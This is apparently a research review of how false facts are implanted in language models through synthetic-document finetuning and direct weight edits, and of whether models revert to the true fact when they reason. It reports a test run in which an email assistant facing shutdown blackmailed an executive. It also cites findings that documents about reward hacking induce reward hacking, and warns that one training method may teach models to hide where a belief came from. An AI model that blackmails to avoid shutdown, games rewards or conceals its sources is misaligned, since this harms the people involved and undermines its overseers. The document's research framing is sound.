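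Varied documents use a fact in different ways. A recipe gives 450°F as an instruction, while an oven manual might treat it as a requirement for the heating element. The model has to predict 450°F after many kinds of text, so it can't rely on one kind of lead-in. Paraphrases of a single description provide much less of this practice.

For implausible facts, the number of different documents affects even direct answers. Slocum and colleagues trained for the same number of steps on 2,000 documents used repeatedly instead of 40,000 documents used once. Belief in the more plausible facts hardly changed. Belief in the egregious claim that programmers skip code below an "ignore below" comment fell from 80% to 50% on open questions.

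The form of a document mattered more than its apparent authority. Plain explanatory texts about a fact were less effective at implanting belief than documents, even with the same total number of tokens. But belief stayed the same whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none.

### Asking the model to doubt what it learned

Using a fact in a task doesn't prove that a model believes it, because a model given the fact in its system prompt also uses it. To distinguish belief from mere use, Slocum and colleagues pressured the models in three ways and then checked which fact they stated.

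- A system prompt told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false. It asked for an answer based on common sense and first principles.
- The researchers showed the model a text containing the implanted fact, told it that the text was partly false, and asked it to identify the error before answering the original question again.
- Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the model over four turns and pointed out contradictions that followed from the implanted fact.

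| Test | Fact in the system prompt | Fact implanted by SDF |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about false training | Belief drops substantially | Belief drops slightly |
| Criticising a text | Belief drops substantially | Belief holds except for the least plausible facts |
| Four-turn debate | The model often gives up the fact | Belief holds for most types of fact |

AlphaEdit again did poorly. The methods' published answers differ, for example, on the 2022 vote in Kansas, where voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections. The implanted story is that it passed with 52%. After the warning about false training, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed, "according to verified information". The prompted and AlphaEdit models both answered that voters had defeated it.

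When the SDF model had to criticise a text about the vote, it raised a confused objection about when a six-week abortion ban took effect, then repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model immediately identified the result as the error.

The published debate is a weaker test than it sounds, because Claude never tells the SDF model the true result. Claude argues that a margin of 52% to 48% was too narrow for such immediate legal changes, but the two are compatible, since a narrow majority is enough to pass an amendment. In its own debate, the prompted model eventually called its account "problematic" but never said that voters had rejected the amendment. It gave up the implanted fact without returning to the reference fact, so this wouldn't count as reversion.

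In another experiment, the researchers confronted the models with real-world facts that contradicted the implanted ones. The SDF models usually kept both, often remarking vaguely that the matter needed a nuanced understanding. They also kept most of the subtle and before-cutoff facts in scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm, whereas a model merely told to pretend gave up such facts much more often.

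Detailed evidence had a much larger effect than argument. When the researchers wrote the beginning of a reply in which the model searched the web and received the full true account, belief in the implanted facts fell substantially. However, a search result containing the false account persuaded the unmodified model to a similar degree for most types of fact, so the drop reflects how much models trust search results in general and isn't good evidence that the implanted belief was weak. It's still a practical problem if an implanted fact is meant to last, because an agent with web access could lose the belief the first time it looked the subject up.

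### The inverse cube law

Llama used the egregious fact about gravity in physics problems but rejected it when it had to criticise a text, which shows how much a model's use of an implanted belief depends on the task. The true law is F = Gm₁m₂/r², so doubling the distance between two bodies reduces the force to a quarter. Under the implanted law, F = Gm₁m₂/r³, it falls to an eighth. The false belief even affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

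A model with ordinary knowledge of astronomy has plenty of grounds for rejecting the law. For a planet on a circular orbit around a star of mass M, gravity must supply the force that keeps it on the circle:

mv²/r = GMm/r³, so v = √(GM)/r.

The time for one orbit is then

T = 2πr/v = 2πr²/√(GM),

which grows with the square of the distance. Under the true law it grows with r^(3/2). Neptune is about 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last 30^(3/2) ≈ 164 Earth years, which is close to the observed value. The implanted law predicts 30² = 900 years.

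Slocum and colleagues anticipated this kind of conflict. They say that a universe context may need to change the length of the Earth's year, for example, or invent a reason why it stays the same. No description can settle every such consequence of a false law of physics, but a false result for one vote in Kansas has far fewer.

The model may not have worked out any of this. Recognising that the formula differs from the one in physics textbooks would be enough. To solve a physics problem, the model applies a law and has no reason to compare two versions of it. A request for criticism indicates that the text contains an error, so the model looks for the claim that fits worst with everything else it has learned, which in a text about gravity is the exponent. In the Kansas text, the vote result was plausible enough to the model that it looked for the error elsewhere.

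The instruction to find an error could also make a model reject things it believes. A useful control would be to show the same SDF model a text with the true inverse square law and again tell it that something in the text was false. If it called the true law an error, its earlier criticism of the implanted law would be little evidence of which one it believed. If it accepted the true law in both tests, the implanted law would look more like a habit limited to solving problems.

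Slocum and colleagues also found that, in some cases, models were moderately better at finding the false claim when told that another model had written the text than when told they had written it themselves. Stating an egregious fact in an SDF model's system prompt, which was meant to support the fact, considerably weakened the model's belief in it. Perhaps models can more easily examine a claim they read than one they recall.

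The gravity case is also relevant to reversion under reasoning, because in the criticism test the model writes down what is wrong before it gives its final answer. The criticism therefore works like a short chain of thought aimed at errors. The test of longer reasoning on Qwen3-32B also prompted the model to look for contradictions, but it included no claim about physics, so gravity would be a good fact to add.

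### What ties a fact to its training format

The training can also determine where a fact appears. In standard SDF, the training objective skips the short tag at the start of each document. If the tag takes up the first m tokens, the model minimises

−Σₜ₌ₘ₊₁ᵀ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The model reads the tag before predicting the document, but never learns to write the tag itself.

Many of the training documents open with the same subject, so without a tag, the model predicts them better if it learns a general tendency to bring that subject up. With a tag, the model can limit this tendency to text that follows the tag. Chat conversations don't contain the tag, so the model rarely raises the subject there. It still gives the implanted fact when a user asks, which means the tag mostly restricts the habit of mentioning the subject rather than the belief.

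The researchers also tried excluding more of the text from the training objective, such as a summary at the top, the first third of the document, or an invented request for the document. Some of these versions weakened the belief, and the short tag was a good compromise. When they included the tag in the training objective, belief fell, especially in the side-by-side comparison and on consequences.

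Training on synthetic chats worked as well as training on documents only when the model also learned to predict the user's turns. This may be because the user's turns add more text about the subject. Another possibility is that the model learns the fact as something about the world when users also take it for granted, but as a way of replying when only the assistant asserts it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

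Of the format changes, telling the model to pretend had the largest effect. Slocum and colleagues wrote a system prompt in which they set out the false story, said it was false, and told the model to act as if it were true. They put this prompt at the start of every synthetic chat during training and removed it for the tests. The table compares the result with other ways of marking the training text as false.

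| Training text | Instruction during training | Belief in later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Warning that the content is false | Weaker for egregious facts, otherwise little changed |
| Documents | Pretend the content is true | Gone for egregious facts, but not for all the others |
| Chats | Warning that the content is false | Weaker for egregious facts only |
| Chats | Pretend the content is true | Gone for all types of fact |

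The warnings were obvious. One version listed the specific false claims in each story, and another described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". Slocum and colleagues suggest that, because of the instruction to pretend, training changes the part of the model that plays roles but not its ordinary answers.

A simpler explanation is that the system prompt already contains the whole story, so the model can reply correctly without storing it in its weights. This can't be the full explanation, because the detailed warnings also summarised the false story and the models learned it anyway. But a chat model probably relies more on a system prompt than on a heading above a document. The researchers could test this explanation by keeping the story in the system prompt during training and leaving out the words about falsehood and pretending.

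Training a chat model on a narrow set of documents can damage it in other ways. Nutter and colleagues therefore studied training the *base model*, the version before chat training, and adding the resulting weight change to the chat model. In simplified form, if training on the documents changes the base weights from θ_b to θ_b + Δ, the chat weights change from θ_c to θ_c + Δ. The chat model can then acquire the belief without being trained on the documents.

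### One model for any fact in its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger deliberately used the prompt's influence on training. They trained their model to take facts from a tag in its prompt so that researchers wouldn't need a new training run for each fact. The training objective covered only the document after the tag.

The main version used about 1,000 false facts and more than half a million training examples. To keep the tag from becoming a sign of falsehood, the researchers included some documents about true facts. They also added ordinary questions, paired with the original model's answers, that had no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant fact. Without these additions, the effect also appeared in conversations that had no tag.

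The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, determined whether a fact stayed tied to the tag. At the lowest of three rates, the model believed the false facts when the tag was present, but without the tag it asserted them no more often than the original model did. At the two higher rates, it asserted them without the tag as well. So a fact can stay tied to a prompt even if the model is never told to pretend, though the ordinary questions in the training data probably helped.

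With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B's belief rate for new facts on simple questions rose from 0.09 to 0.65 after training on 100 facts. Each tenfold increase in the number of training facts then added about 0.1, bringing the rate to 0.86 at 10,000 facts.

Sutradhar and Roger define the belief rate as the share of answers that act on the fact and never name the prompt as its source. But a separate count of such answers gives about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000, lower than the belief rates of 0.65 and 0.86. Those rates may therefore include some answers that named the prompt.

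Adding more documents about the same facts helped much less than adding more facts. With 40 training facts, the model acted on a new fact without naming the prompt at a rate of 0.21 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. The model apparently needs training on many different facts before it treats a new one as its own, which resembles the result on document variety.

The ability carried over less well to unfamiliar material. On facts from two public datasets, the rate without naming the prompt was about 0.16 after training on 100 facts and about 0.6 after training on 4,000. When the tag contained a news article or a policy document instead of a single sentence, the rate fell from 0.77 to about 0.4.

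A fact in a prompt doesn't necessarily benefit from a lack of competing knowledge in the model. Facts about events after the training cutoff were a weak point, even though they don't conflict with anything the model learned in training. The model has no other source for these facts, so it tends to attribute what it says about them to the prompt.

The implanted belief was weaker under push-back than on simple questions. The researchers asked the model whether a false statement was accurate, then told it twice that reliable sources disagreed. The original model asserted the false fact throughout in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47%. Models trained by SDF on a single fact did so more often. The remaining 53% includes conversations in which the trained model never asserted the fact, so it isn't a reversion rate. Measuring reversion would require taking only the conversations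 in which the model first asserted the fact and finding the share in which it later gave way.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to stop the model from naming the prompt, rewarding a response only if it acted on the fact and mentioned the prompt in neither the chain of thought nor the answer. This raised the share that withstood push-back to 55%. They warn that such training may teach the model to hide the source without changing how firmly it believes the fact. They also examined the model's activations for signs that it considered the facts false.

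A test of reversion that checks only whether the model kept the implanted fact can give a perfect score to a model that has stopped reasoning. In one failed run, the learning rate was too high, and the model stopped writing more than a few words of reasoning while its belief rate rose to 1.0.

Short question-and-answer examples failed much as answer-only supervision did in the editing experiments. An early version raised belief to 90%, but the model named the prompt more often. When the researchers later added such examples to the document training, the model still didn't learn to use the facts in practical tasks. They attribute this to the lack of reasoning in the examples.

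Some of the test questions also made the task easier. One gave a false date for Python in the tag and asked how much older or younger Python was than Facebook, "based on this account". A model could answer correctly by following the prompt, without believing the date.

A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, didn't solve the problem. After the same kind of training, it acted on about 90% of new facts, but in at most 20% of cases it did so without naming the prompt. It mostly treated the tag as something to follow.

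The researchers also tested whether a fact in the tag could change what this larger model does. In the scenario, an email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. A version of the model that had also gone through reinforcement learning blackmailed the executive in 13 of 120 runs with no added fact, and in 8 of 120 when they added to the tag that the situation was real. The difference is too small to show an effect. Few runs had shown any sign that the model suspected a test, so there was little suspicion for the fact to remove.

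### Documents that changed opinions but not tasks

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, found much less transfer from documents than Slocum and colleagues did. Training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses changed the sentiment of their answers to closely related questions, but didn't change their behaviour on practical tasks or their answers to loosely related questions.

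The researchers also trained models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views. The effect was weaker on questions further from politics, but it still influenced results on a practical task that measured gender bias. They conclude that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than beliefs implanted through documents.

In that comparison, both the format and the content of the training differ. Political opinions could affect a task about gender more directly than facts about factory farming affect most other tasks. Slocum and colleagues found that chats worked no better than documents, so the conversation format probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

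The two studies also measured different things. Slocum and colleagues chose tasks in which the implanted fact would make a difference and checked for specific details of the false story. The other study measured a change in sentiment, which is much vaguer. A model could learn many facts about factory farming and become more critical of it, but still have no reason to change how it writes a shopping list or a business plan unless the task raised the issue.

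Scoring could widen the gap. If most answers to a practical task show no sign of the implanted belief, a comparison of average behaviour before and after training will show almost no change. Slocum and colleagues would discard most of these answers as ambiguous and calculate the score from the rest. The two methods could therefore give different results for the same model without either being wrong.

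Document variety is another possible cause. When Slocum and colleagues trained on paraphrases, they found the same pattern as in the ICML paper, where answers to direct questions changed but behaviour elsewhere did not. Smaller models or fewer documents could have a similar effect. Training the same model on both sets of documents and scoring all answers by the same rule would show which of these differences matters.

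Training documents can influence a model's actions in some cases. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary experiments on *reward hacking*, getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. They trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude tends to reward hack but contained no examples of it. The models then did it more or less often, depending on what the documents claimed. These documents described how an AI assistant behaves, so they were more closely related to what the model does as an assistant than documents about farming are.

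A change in behaviour must also be specific to count as use of the implanted fact. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that in a 3-billion-parameter model, false facts from documents changed related beliefs in the expected direction, but also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. Control beliefs were more stable in Llama 3 8B, but the new facts didn't always spread strongly to related beliefs. If unrelated beliefs also change, a different answer on a practical task may come from general damage to the model's knowledge.

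## Where the implanted fact is stored

Llama 3.3 applies the implanted inverse cube law in physics problems but identifies the law as an error when a text states it, so training can't have removed everything the model knew about gravity. There are three main hypotheses about what happens to the original fact and the implanted one.

- *Overwriting*: the new fact replaces the old one, which is no longer in the weights.
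- *Competition*: the weights hold both facts, and the model gives whichever is stronger at that point in the text.
- *Conditional storage*: the weights hold the new fact behind a condition, such as a form of question, a type of text or a persona. When the condition isn't met, the model answers as it did before.

| Hypothesis | Expected pattern of reversion |
|---|---|
| Overwriting | None, except by chance |
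| Competition | More common when the old fact is well established or the text contains reminders of it |
| Conditional storage | Common once the text no longer meets the condition, with or without reminders |

Reversion rules out complete overwriting, because a model can't reliably return to 350°F if nothing in its weights leads there. But the edit could still have removed the direct link to the old fact. *ThinkEval* (2025) describes an edit that moves Harry Potter from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny, another school of magic. The edited model may still store the facts that Ron Weasley was Potter's schoolmate, that Weasley was in Gryffindor, and that Gryffindor is part of Hogwarts. By reasoning through these steps, the model can work out that Potter attended Hogwarts, even if it no longer stores that fact directly.

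Reversion alone can't decide between competition and conditional storage. Suppose that the old fact has strength o, the new fact has strength n, and g is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the text meets the condition. Let the model give the new fact with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(gn − o)).

With n = 5, o = 3 and g = 1, the probability is 88%. Reasoning could lower it to 27% by bringing up reminders that raise o to 6, or by taking the model away from the familiar question format and lowering g to 0.4. Either change alone produces the same answers, so researchers would have to measure the two strengths separately, inside the model, to tell the two cases apart.

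Models do store some implanted beliefs conditionally. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats with an instruction to pretend, the belief disappeared once they removed the instruction. Smith and colleagues warn that beliefs implanted by SDF could also be role-play or tied to a context. They suspect that whether a belief is tied to a context depends mostly on what it is about, not on how the model acquired it. The results for Llama fit this suspicion, since the same method produced a belief about gravity that depended on the task and a belief about the Kansas vote that held up in most tests.

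### Undoing a direct edit

Several groups have recovered the original fact after a direct edit without knowing what it was, so the edit had not overwritten it.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for weights that every ROME or MEMIT edit depends on. They trained a mask, a grid of zeros and ones that switches off selected weights in an edited layer. One mask had to work for 3,000 edits, such as one that makes Marie Curie the discoverer of krypton instead of radium. They applied it to 1,700 edits it hadn't been trained on, in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The mask switched off between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the layer, and the model again preferred the original answer in 68% to 82% of cases. On a stricter measure, the masked model's most likely next token matched the unedited model's in 60% to 78% of cases.

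The mask was trained on edits to other facts, so these answers must have come from the rest of the model. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress old facts rather than overwrite them. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's signal for the new answer 35 times as strong as normal. Later attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, then picked up this signal and suppressed the original fact. ROME edits a feedforward layer, which processes each token separately, but the feedforward layers after it behaved much as they had before the edit.

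When the researchers kept the mask active during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They take this to mean that edits need the masked weights. But more than a third of the edits still worked, so ROME can sometimes succeed without those weights. The researchers didn't test AlphaEdit.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, reversed edits without any training. Any matrix M can be written as a sum of simple matrices, ordered from the largest contribution to the smallest:

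M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

ROME adds a single rank-one matrix to the weights. If the addition is large, it should show up mainly in the first few terms of the weights' singular value decomposition, so researchers deleted those terms, without using the original weights or any information about the edit. Across 310 edits, the best setting restored the model's original output in 94.5% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and 63% for Qwen2.5 7B. Deleting one term restored 87% for GPT-2 XL but only 5% for Llama, because the edit to Llama was spread over several terms.

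Suppressing the new answer didn't always bring back the old one. At the best setting, Qwen still gave the new answer in 26% of cases and neither answer in another 11%.

*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) presents a method for undoing some edits while keeping others. On GPT-2 XL with ROME, the method reached 96% agreement on the edits it was meant to reverse but only 74% on those it was meant to keep. Edits to different facts are therefore hard to separate completely, which fits the finding that they share weights.

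### Old answers in the attention layers

Removing part of an edit from the weights can recover the old fact, but reasoning leaves the weights unchanged. Xie and colleagues studied how an edited model can return to the old answer without such a change. They used the *logit lens*, which converts a middle layer's activations into next-token probabilities as if they came from the last layer. This gives a rough idea of which answer is most probable at each layer.

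In the later layers, some attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) strongly promoted the old answer. When the researchers switched these heads off in Llama 3 8B after a ROME edit, the average probability of the old answer fell from 57% to 36%, while that of the new answer rose only from 16% to 21%. The heads contribute to the return of the old answer but don't account for all of it.

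However, every prompt in this experiment contained the old answer or a summary about it, so the heads might have copied the answer from the prompt rather than stored it. In a chain of thought, the model has to produce the old answer from its weights at least once. After that, the same heads could copy it forward, making the model more likely to give it instead of the implanted answer.

*From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) describes a test closer to reasoning, in which the edited model first writes about the subject and then chooses between the old and new answers. The researchers report that old knowledge resurfaces, but this prompt also names the old answer.

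Edited facts also look different from ordinary knowledge as the model processes a question. *STEAM* (2025) used the logit lens to show that the probability of a genuine fact rose gradually from layer to layer, while that of an edited fact jumped from the middle layers onwards. The paper interprets the jump as a shortcut that bypasses the model's normal way of recalling facts. If so, a chain of thought that recalls the subject in the normal way could fail to retrieve the edited fact.

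### Routes to a finetuned fact

Finetuning can store a fact so that the model can retrieve it by more than one route. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) finetuned four small models on made-up facts about which actors had appeared together in films. They then ran each original model on sentences about these films and swapped in the finetuned weights only at chosen tokens.

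The model did nearly as well as the fully finetuned one when it used the finetuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer, and it got almost nothing right when it used them everywhere except those two places. For some models and sentences, one of the two places was enough. The model adds the new information to its representation of the actor at the name and retrieves it at the last token. The results were similar when the researchers used real films and actors but shuffled the casts, so that the new facts contradicted real ones.

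In the lookup at the last token, the feedforward networks in the final layers had to be trained on the fact itself, but the attention part could come from a model that had seen texts of the same form without that fact. This suggests that storage could be conditional because the model retrieves the fact from its weights partly through mechanisms it learned from one kind of text.

*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar dependence in questions with several steps, such as which country an athlete's sport comes from. In GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, some neurons respond to the unstated middle step (the sport) and activate others that lead to the answer. An edit works best if it changes both groups. Leaving the first group out of the edit reduced performance by 16.5%, and leaving out the second reduced it by 40.5%.

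*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes an editing method that also targets these connections. After such an edit, the new middle step's median rank among all possible tokens at the final layer, measured with the logit lens, improved from 1,072 to 34. The edited fact had therefore become part of how the model computed its answer. Neither study examined a long chain of written reasoning, in which the fact would come up in many contexts.

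### What standard truth probes find

For facts learned from synthetic documents, most of the internal evidence comes from *truth probes*, which read from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. If h is the vector of activations at the end of a statement, a typical probe calculates

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where researchers fit w and b on statements whose truth they know.

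Slocum and colleagues trained probes on layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 true and false answers to general knowledge questions. They gave the probes two statements about each implanted fact, one with the implanted answer and one with the reference answer. The score was the share of cases in which the probe classified the implanted statement as true and the reference statement as false.

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) scored high on all but the most egregious facts, so training on documents changed how the model represented both the implanted fact and the one it contradicts. This is evidence against a simple form of competition in which the model regards both facts as true. The old fact may still be stored, since a model can store a claim and represent it as false.

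Models with the fact in their system prompt also scored high on the probe, although they abandoned the fact easily under pressure. The probe may therefore measure what the model will assert in the current context rather than a stable belief. It also read statements only when they were answers to multiple-choice questions. To test for conditional storage, researchers would have to apply the same probe while the model criticises a text. If the reading for the inverse cube law then changed from true to false, that would show that the representation itself depends on the task.

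### Probes that search for any difference

Implanted facts can resemble true ones on a standard probe but still differ in some other way. Slocum and colleagues trained *adversarial probes* to look for such differences.

1. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true facts in one model, Llama 3.1 8B.
2. They added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing, for a total of 60.
3. They trained a linear probe on layer 15 to separate true from false statements on 59 of these subjects, including the implanted falsehoods.
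4. They tested the probe on the remaining subject, and repeated this for each of the 60.

The implanted true facts are a control. Without them, a probe could do well by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents, whether or not they were true.

The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. When the researchers left out the implanted true facts, the probes detected more of the falsehoods about events before the cutoff, but still missed some of them and all of those about events after it.

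The after-cutoff facts provide little evidence about storage, because the model had no old fact for them to overwrite or compete with. The three before-cutoff facts are more informative, since each contradicted the training data and a probe designed to detect the implanted fact still classified it as true. But three facts are a small sample, and the probes could detect only linear differences in one layer of a fairly small model.

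### Why a detectable fact may still be believed

A probe may pick out implanted facts by detecting something other than disbelief. Slocum and colleagues examined what one of their adversarial probes relied on using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features that researchers can try to interpret. Besides features for truth and falsehood, they unexpectedly found features for hypothetical scenarios, which made the probe more likely to call a statement false, and features for normal or conventional content, which made it less likely to do so.

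The second kind could come from the style of the training documents, which used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text. The model may have learned the implanted fact as surprising but true. The link with hypotheticals is more relevant to reversion. If a model stores a fact as true only within an imagined scenario, the storage is conditional, which would fit the chains of thought in which edited models call a fact fictional. Researchers could test this by turning the feature up or down while the model reasons and checking whether the model reverts more or less often.

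Training on a narrow subject leaves traces in a model even when the training contains no false claims. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared activations before and after finetuning on the first five tokens of unrelated web texts. The differences revealed the subject of the training, both for models trained on false facts and for one trained to love cats. An AI agent with access to these differences was more than 30 times better at identifying details of the training than agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces.

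Slocum and colleagues found something similar when they asked models to name false information from their recent training. The models sometimes named the implanted fact, but they did so about as often when asked for true information. Their answers reflected how prominent the subject was in training and had little to do with whether the models treated it as false.

### The Jacobian lens

Sutradhar and Roger checked whether words such as "false" and "wrong" come up inside the model when it reads an implanted fact, rather than training a probe on examples of truth and falsehood. They used the *Jacobian lens*, a refinement of the logit lens. The logit lens works poorly if middle layers represent information differently from the last one. The Jacobian lens corrects for this with a matrix J_l for each layer l, which approximates how a change in that layer's activations h_l affects the final activations.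 It then converts J_l h_l into a ranking of possible tokens.

Their *falsity readout* is the number of the ten highest-ranked tokens that appear on a list of words for falsehood or confusion. The list has 15 English and 35 Chinese words, because the Qwen models also produce Chinese words internally. The table shows the average for Qwen3-8B over layers 16 to 28, measured just after the model reads a fact in the tag in its system prompt.

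| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity readout |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF on one fact | The false fact it learned | 0.006 |
| SDF on one fact | False facts that other models learned | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe facts in the tag | False | 0.013 |

SDF thus removed almost all of the sign of falsehood for the implanted fact, while much of it remained for other false facts. This is hard to explain if the model had only learned to repeat a claim it still represented as false. But the readout for the other facts was also about 40% lower than in the original model, so the training seems to have weakened the sign of falsehood in general.

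This general effect was stronger in the models trained to take facts from the tag. When the researchers put simple false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the readout was 1.74 for the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 for the trained ones. With the tag, it was 1.46 for the original model and close to zero for the trained ones. To check whether the lens had stopped working after training, the researchers fitted a new lens to each trained model and got the same results.

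Sutradhar and Roger also compared the readout with how models respond to push-back, which makes it the closest thing to an internal measure of reversion. They used 80 facts and four conversations about each. The version trained by reinforcement learning gave up facts more often when their falsity readout was higher (a rank correlation of −0.37 between the readout and keeping the fact). When a fact that this version never kept is paired with one that it kept at least once, the never-kept fact has the higher readout in 79% of cases. The version without reinforcement learning showed no such relation (0.03). The readout may therefore predict reversion in some models, but it isn't a general test.

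The readout in the table also measures how a model reacts to a claim it has just read. It doesn't cover cases where a model recalls 350°F in the middle of its reasoning and the prompt states neither temperature.

### Telling real things from invented ones

The general weakening also appears in a test that doesn't mention the implanted fact. Sutradhar and Roger repeated the real-or-fictional test of Nutter and colleagues on their own models, with reasoning off, and calculated

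p = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

from the probabilities of the next word. They used 24 pairs of similar things, one real and one invented, such as the minerals olivine and "orrenite". The *separation* is the average p for the real things minus the average for the invented ones, so a model that distinguishes them perfectly scores 1.

| Qwen3-8B | p for real things | p for invented things | Separation |
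|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained to believe facts in the tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |
| SDF on one fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

After SDF on a single fact, the models recognised real things as well as before, but they gave invented things a one in three chance of being real. Well-known fictional names such as Hogwarts were less affected, with the average p rising only from 0.002 to 0.063.

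This change could help an implanted fact survive reasoning without making the fact stronger, as with the models of Nutter and colleagues. It would help most with stories about invented people or effects, such as the fictional discoverer of the Fibonacci effect in trading. It would help less with the cake fact, because the model has learned both temperatures.

### How small a change can carry a fact

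Implanting a belief doesn't require a large change to the weights. Slocum and colleagues normally used adapters of rank 64, but they also tried rank 1. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, a rank-1 adapter has only 16,384 trainable numbers, compared with about a million at rank 64. The rank-1 adapters worked much worse after one pass through the 40,000 documents, but after ten passes they implanted the facts strongly.

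At rank 1, the adapter's matrices B and A shrink to a column b and a row aᵀ. For an input x, the adapted matrix gives

Wx + b(a·x).

The adapter can only add a multiple of one fixed vector, b. That multiple is a·x, and where it is zero, the model behaves as it did before training. An adapter trained on varied documents presumably learns a vector a that makes a·x nonzero in many contexts. The fact would then be stored conditionally, but under a condition that nearly all inputs meet.

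A change this small probably didn't erase everything that supports the old fact. But its size doesn't explain why facts learned from documents survive reasoning better than facts edited in directly, because a ROME edit is also a rank-1 change. The two methods differ in where they change the model and which texts the change is fitted to.

Ren and colleagues argue that even small edits can do a lot of damage because of the geometry of a model's activations. In some directions, activations vary a great deal from one text to another, while in others they hardly vary at all. Let σ_k measure the total variation along direction k over n texts, so that the typical size of the activations in that direction is σ_k/√n. If an edit shifts the activations by c_k in that direction, the relative change is

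R_k = √n |c_k| / σ_k.

In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, σ ranged from about 0.00004 in the weakest direction to about 4,900 in the strongest. The same shift would be over 100 million times larger, relative to normal activity, in the weakest direction than in the strongest. The researchers found that a single edit often changed the activations in many weak directions by more than their normal size.

The theory assumes that edits are small and that the main directions stay roughly the same, and these assumptions become less accurate as edits accumulate. Later layers might also ignore a direction that is normally almost inactive, so a large relative change in it may not matter. Ren and colleagues explicitly don't assume that the weak directions carry meaning. Their theory may explain why repeated edits damage a model's reasoning, but it doesn't predict that the model will return to the old fact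 in particular. The formula also applies to any change in the weights, including changes made by SDF, so it can't explain on its own why the two methods give different results.

### The moment of reversion

None of these experiments followed a model's activations as it switched from the implanted fact to the reference fact in a chain of thought. The Qwen3-32B model that wrote that people in Japan speak Swedish and then corrected itself would be a good subject. Researchers could apply the Jacobian lens to each token of its reasoning and record how highly the lens ranks "Swedish" and "Japanese".

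If the two facts compete, both should rank fairly high from the start, and "Japanese" should rise as the model recalls more about Japan. If the new fact is stored behind a condition, "Swedish" should drop when the reasoning moves away from the form of the training questions, even before the Japanese language comes up. If the edit erased the direct link, "Japanese" should rank low until the model has written other facts from which it can work out the answer.

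## Whether reversion shows that the model never believed the fact

If a model recommends 450°F in a direct answer and 350°F after a page of reasoning, it's tempting to conclude that it never believed in 450°F and had only learned to say it. Slocum and colleagues reason this way about facts in a system prompt. When they told the model to question what it had learned, it gave up many of those facts, and they took this as a sign that its underlying belief had never changed. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

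1. To believe a claim is to assert it and use it across contexts, including on reflection.
2. The model gives up the claim when it reflects.
3. Therefore the model didn't believe the claim, even when it asserted it.

The first premise is close to what Slocum and colleagues call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. But the argument requires a stricter premise, that real beliefs always survive reflection.

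### Real beliefs that reflection removes

People often give up real beliefs after thinking about them. Someone who is sure that a shop is open can remember that today is a public holiday and change their mind without learning anything new, but they did believe the shop was open until then.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, compare edits to language models with philosophical theories of *belief revision*, which describe how a rational agent should change its beliefs when new information contradicts them. The classical theory assumes that the agent already sees every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it would never change its mind through reflection alone. People and language models aren't like this. Under the theory, an agent whose beliefs conflict should give up those that explain the least and carry the least information. A model that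 has learned 450°F as an isolated fact and then recalls many recipes with 350°F would be following this rule if it dropped the new fact.

A belief can also be partial. Suppose a model gives 450°F a 60% chance of being right, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. It then recalls evidence that is ten times as likely if the right answer is 350°F. The odds fall to 0.15 to 1, a probability of about 13%. The model's answer changes to 350°F, although it did give 450°F the higher probability at first.

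However, a person who changes their mind usually keeps the new view. The model's weights stay the same, so it will recommend 450°F again in the next conversation. In this respect it resembles someone who says Sydney is the capital of Australia whenever they answer quickly, but remembers Canberra whenever they think about it. Most of us would say this person knows the capital but keeps making the same mistake.

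The chain of thought can help show whether a model changed its mind about an implanted fact or reverted without considering it. The model that called Harry Thaw's implanted marriage fictional had at least considered the marriage before rejecting it. When a model edited with AlphaEdit had to name Estonia's head of state, the published part of its reasoning never mentioned the implanted president, so there is little sign that it had a belief to give up.

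### Ordinary knowledge also gives way

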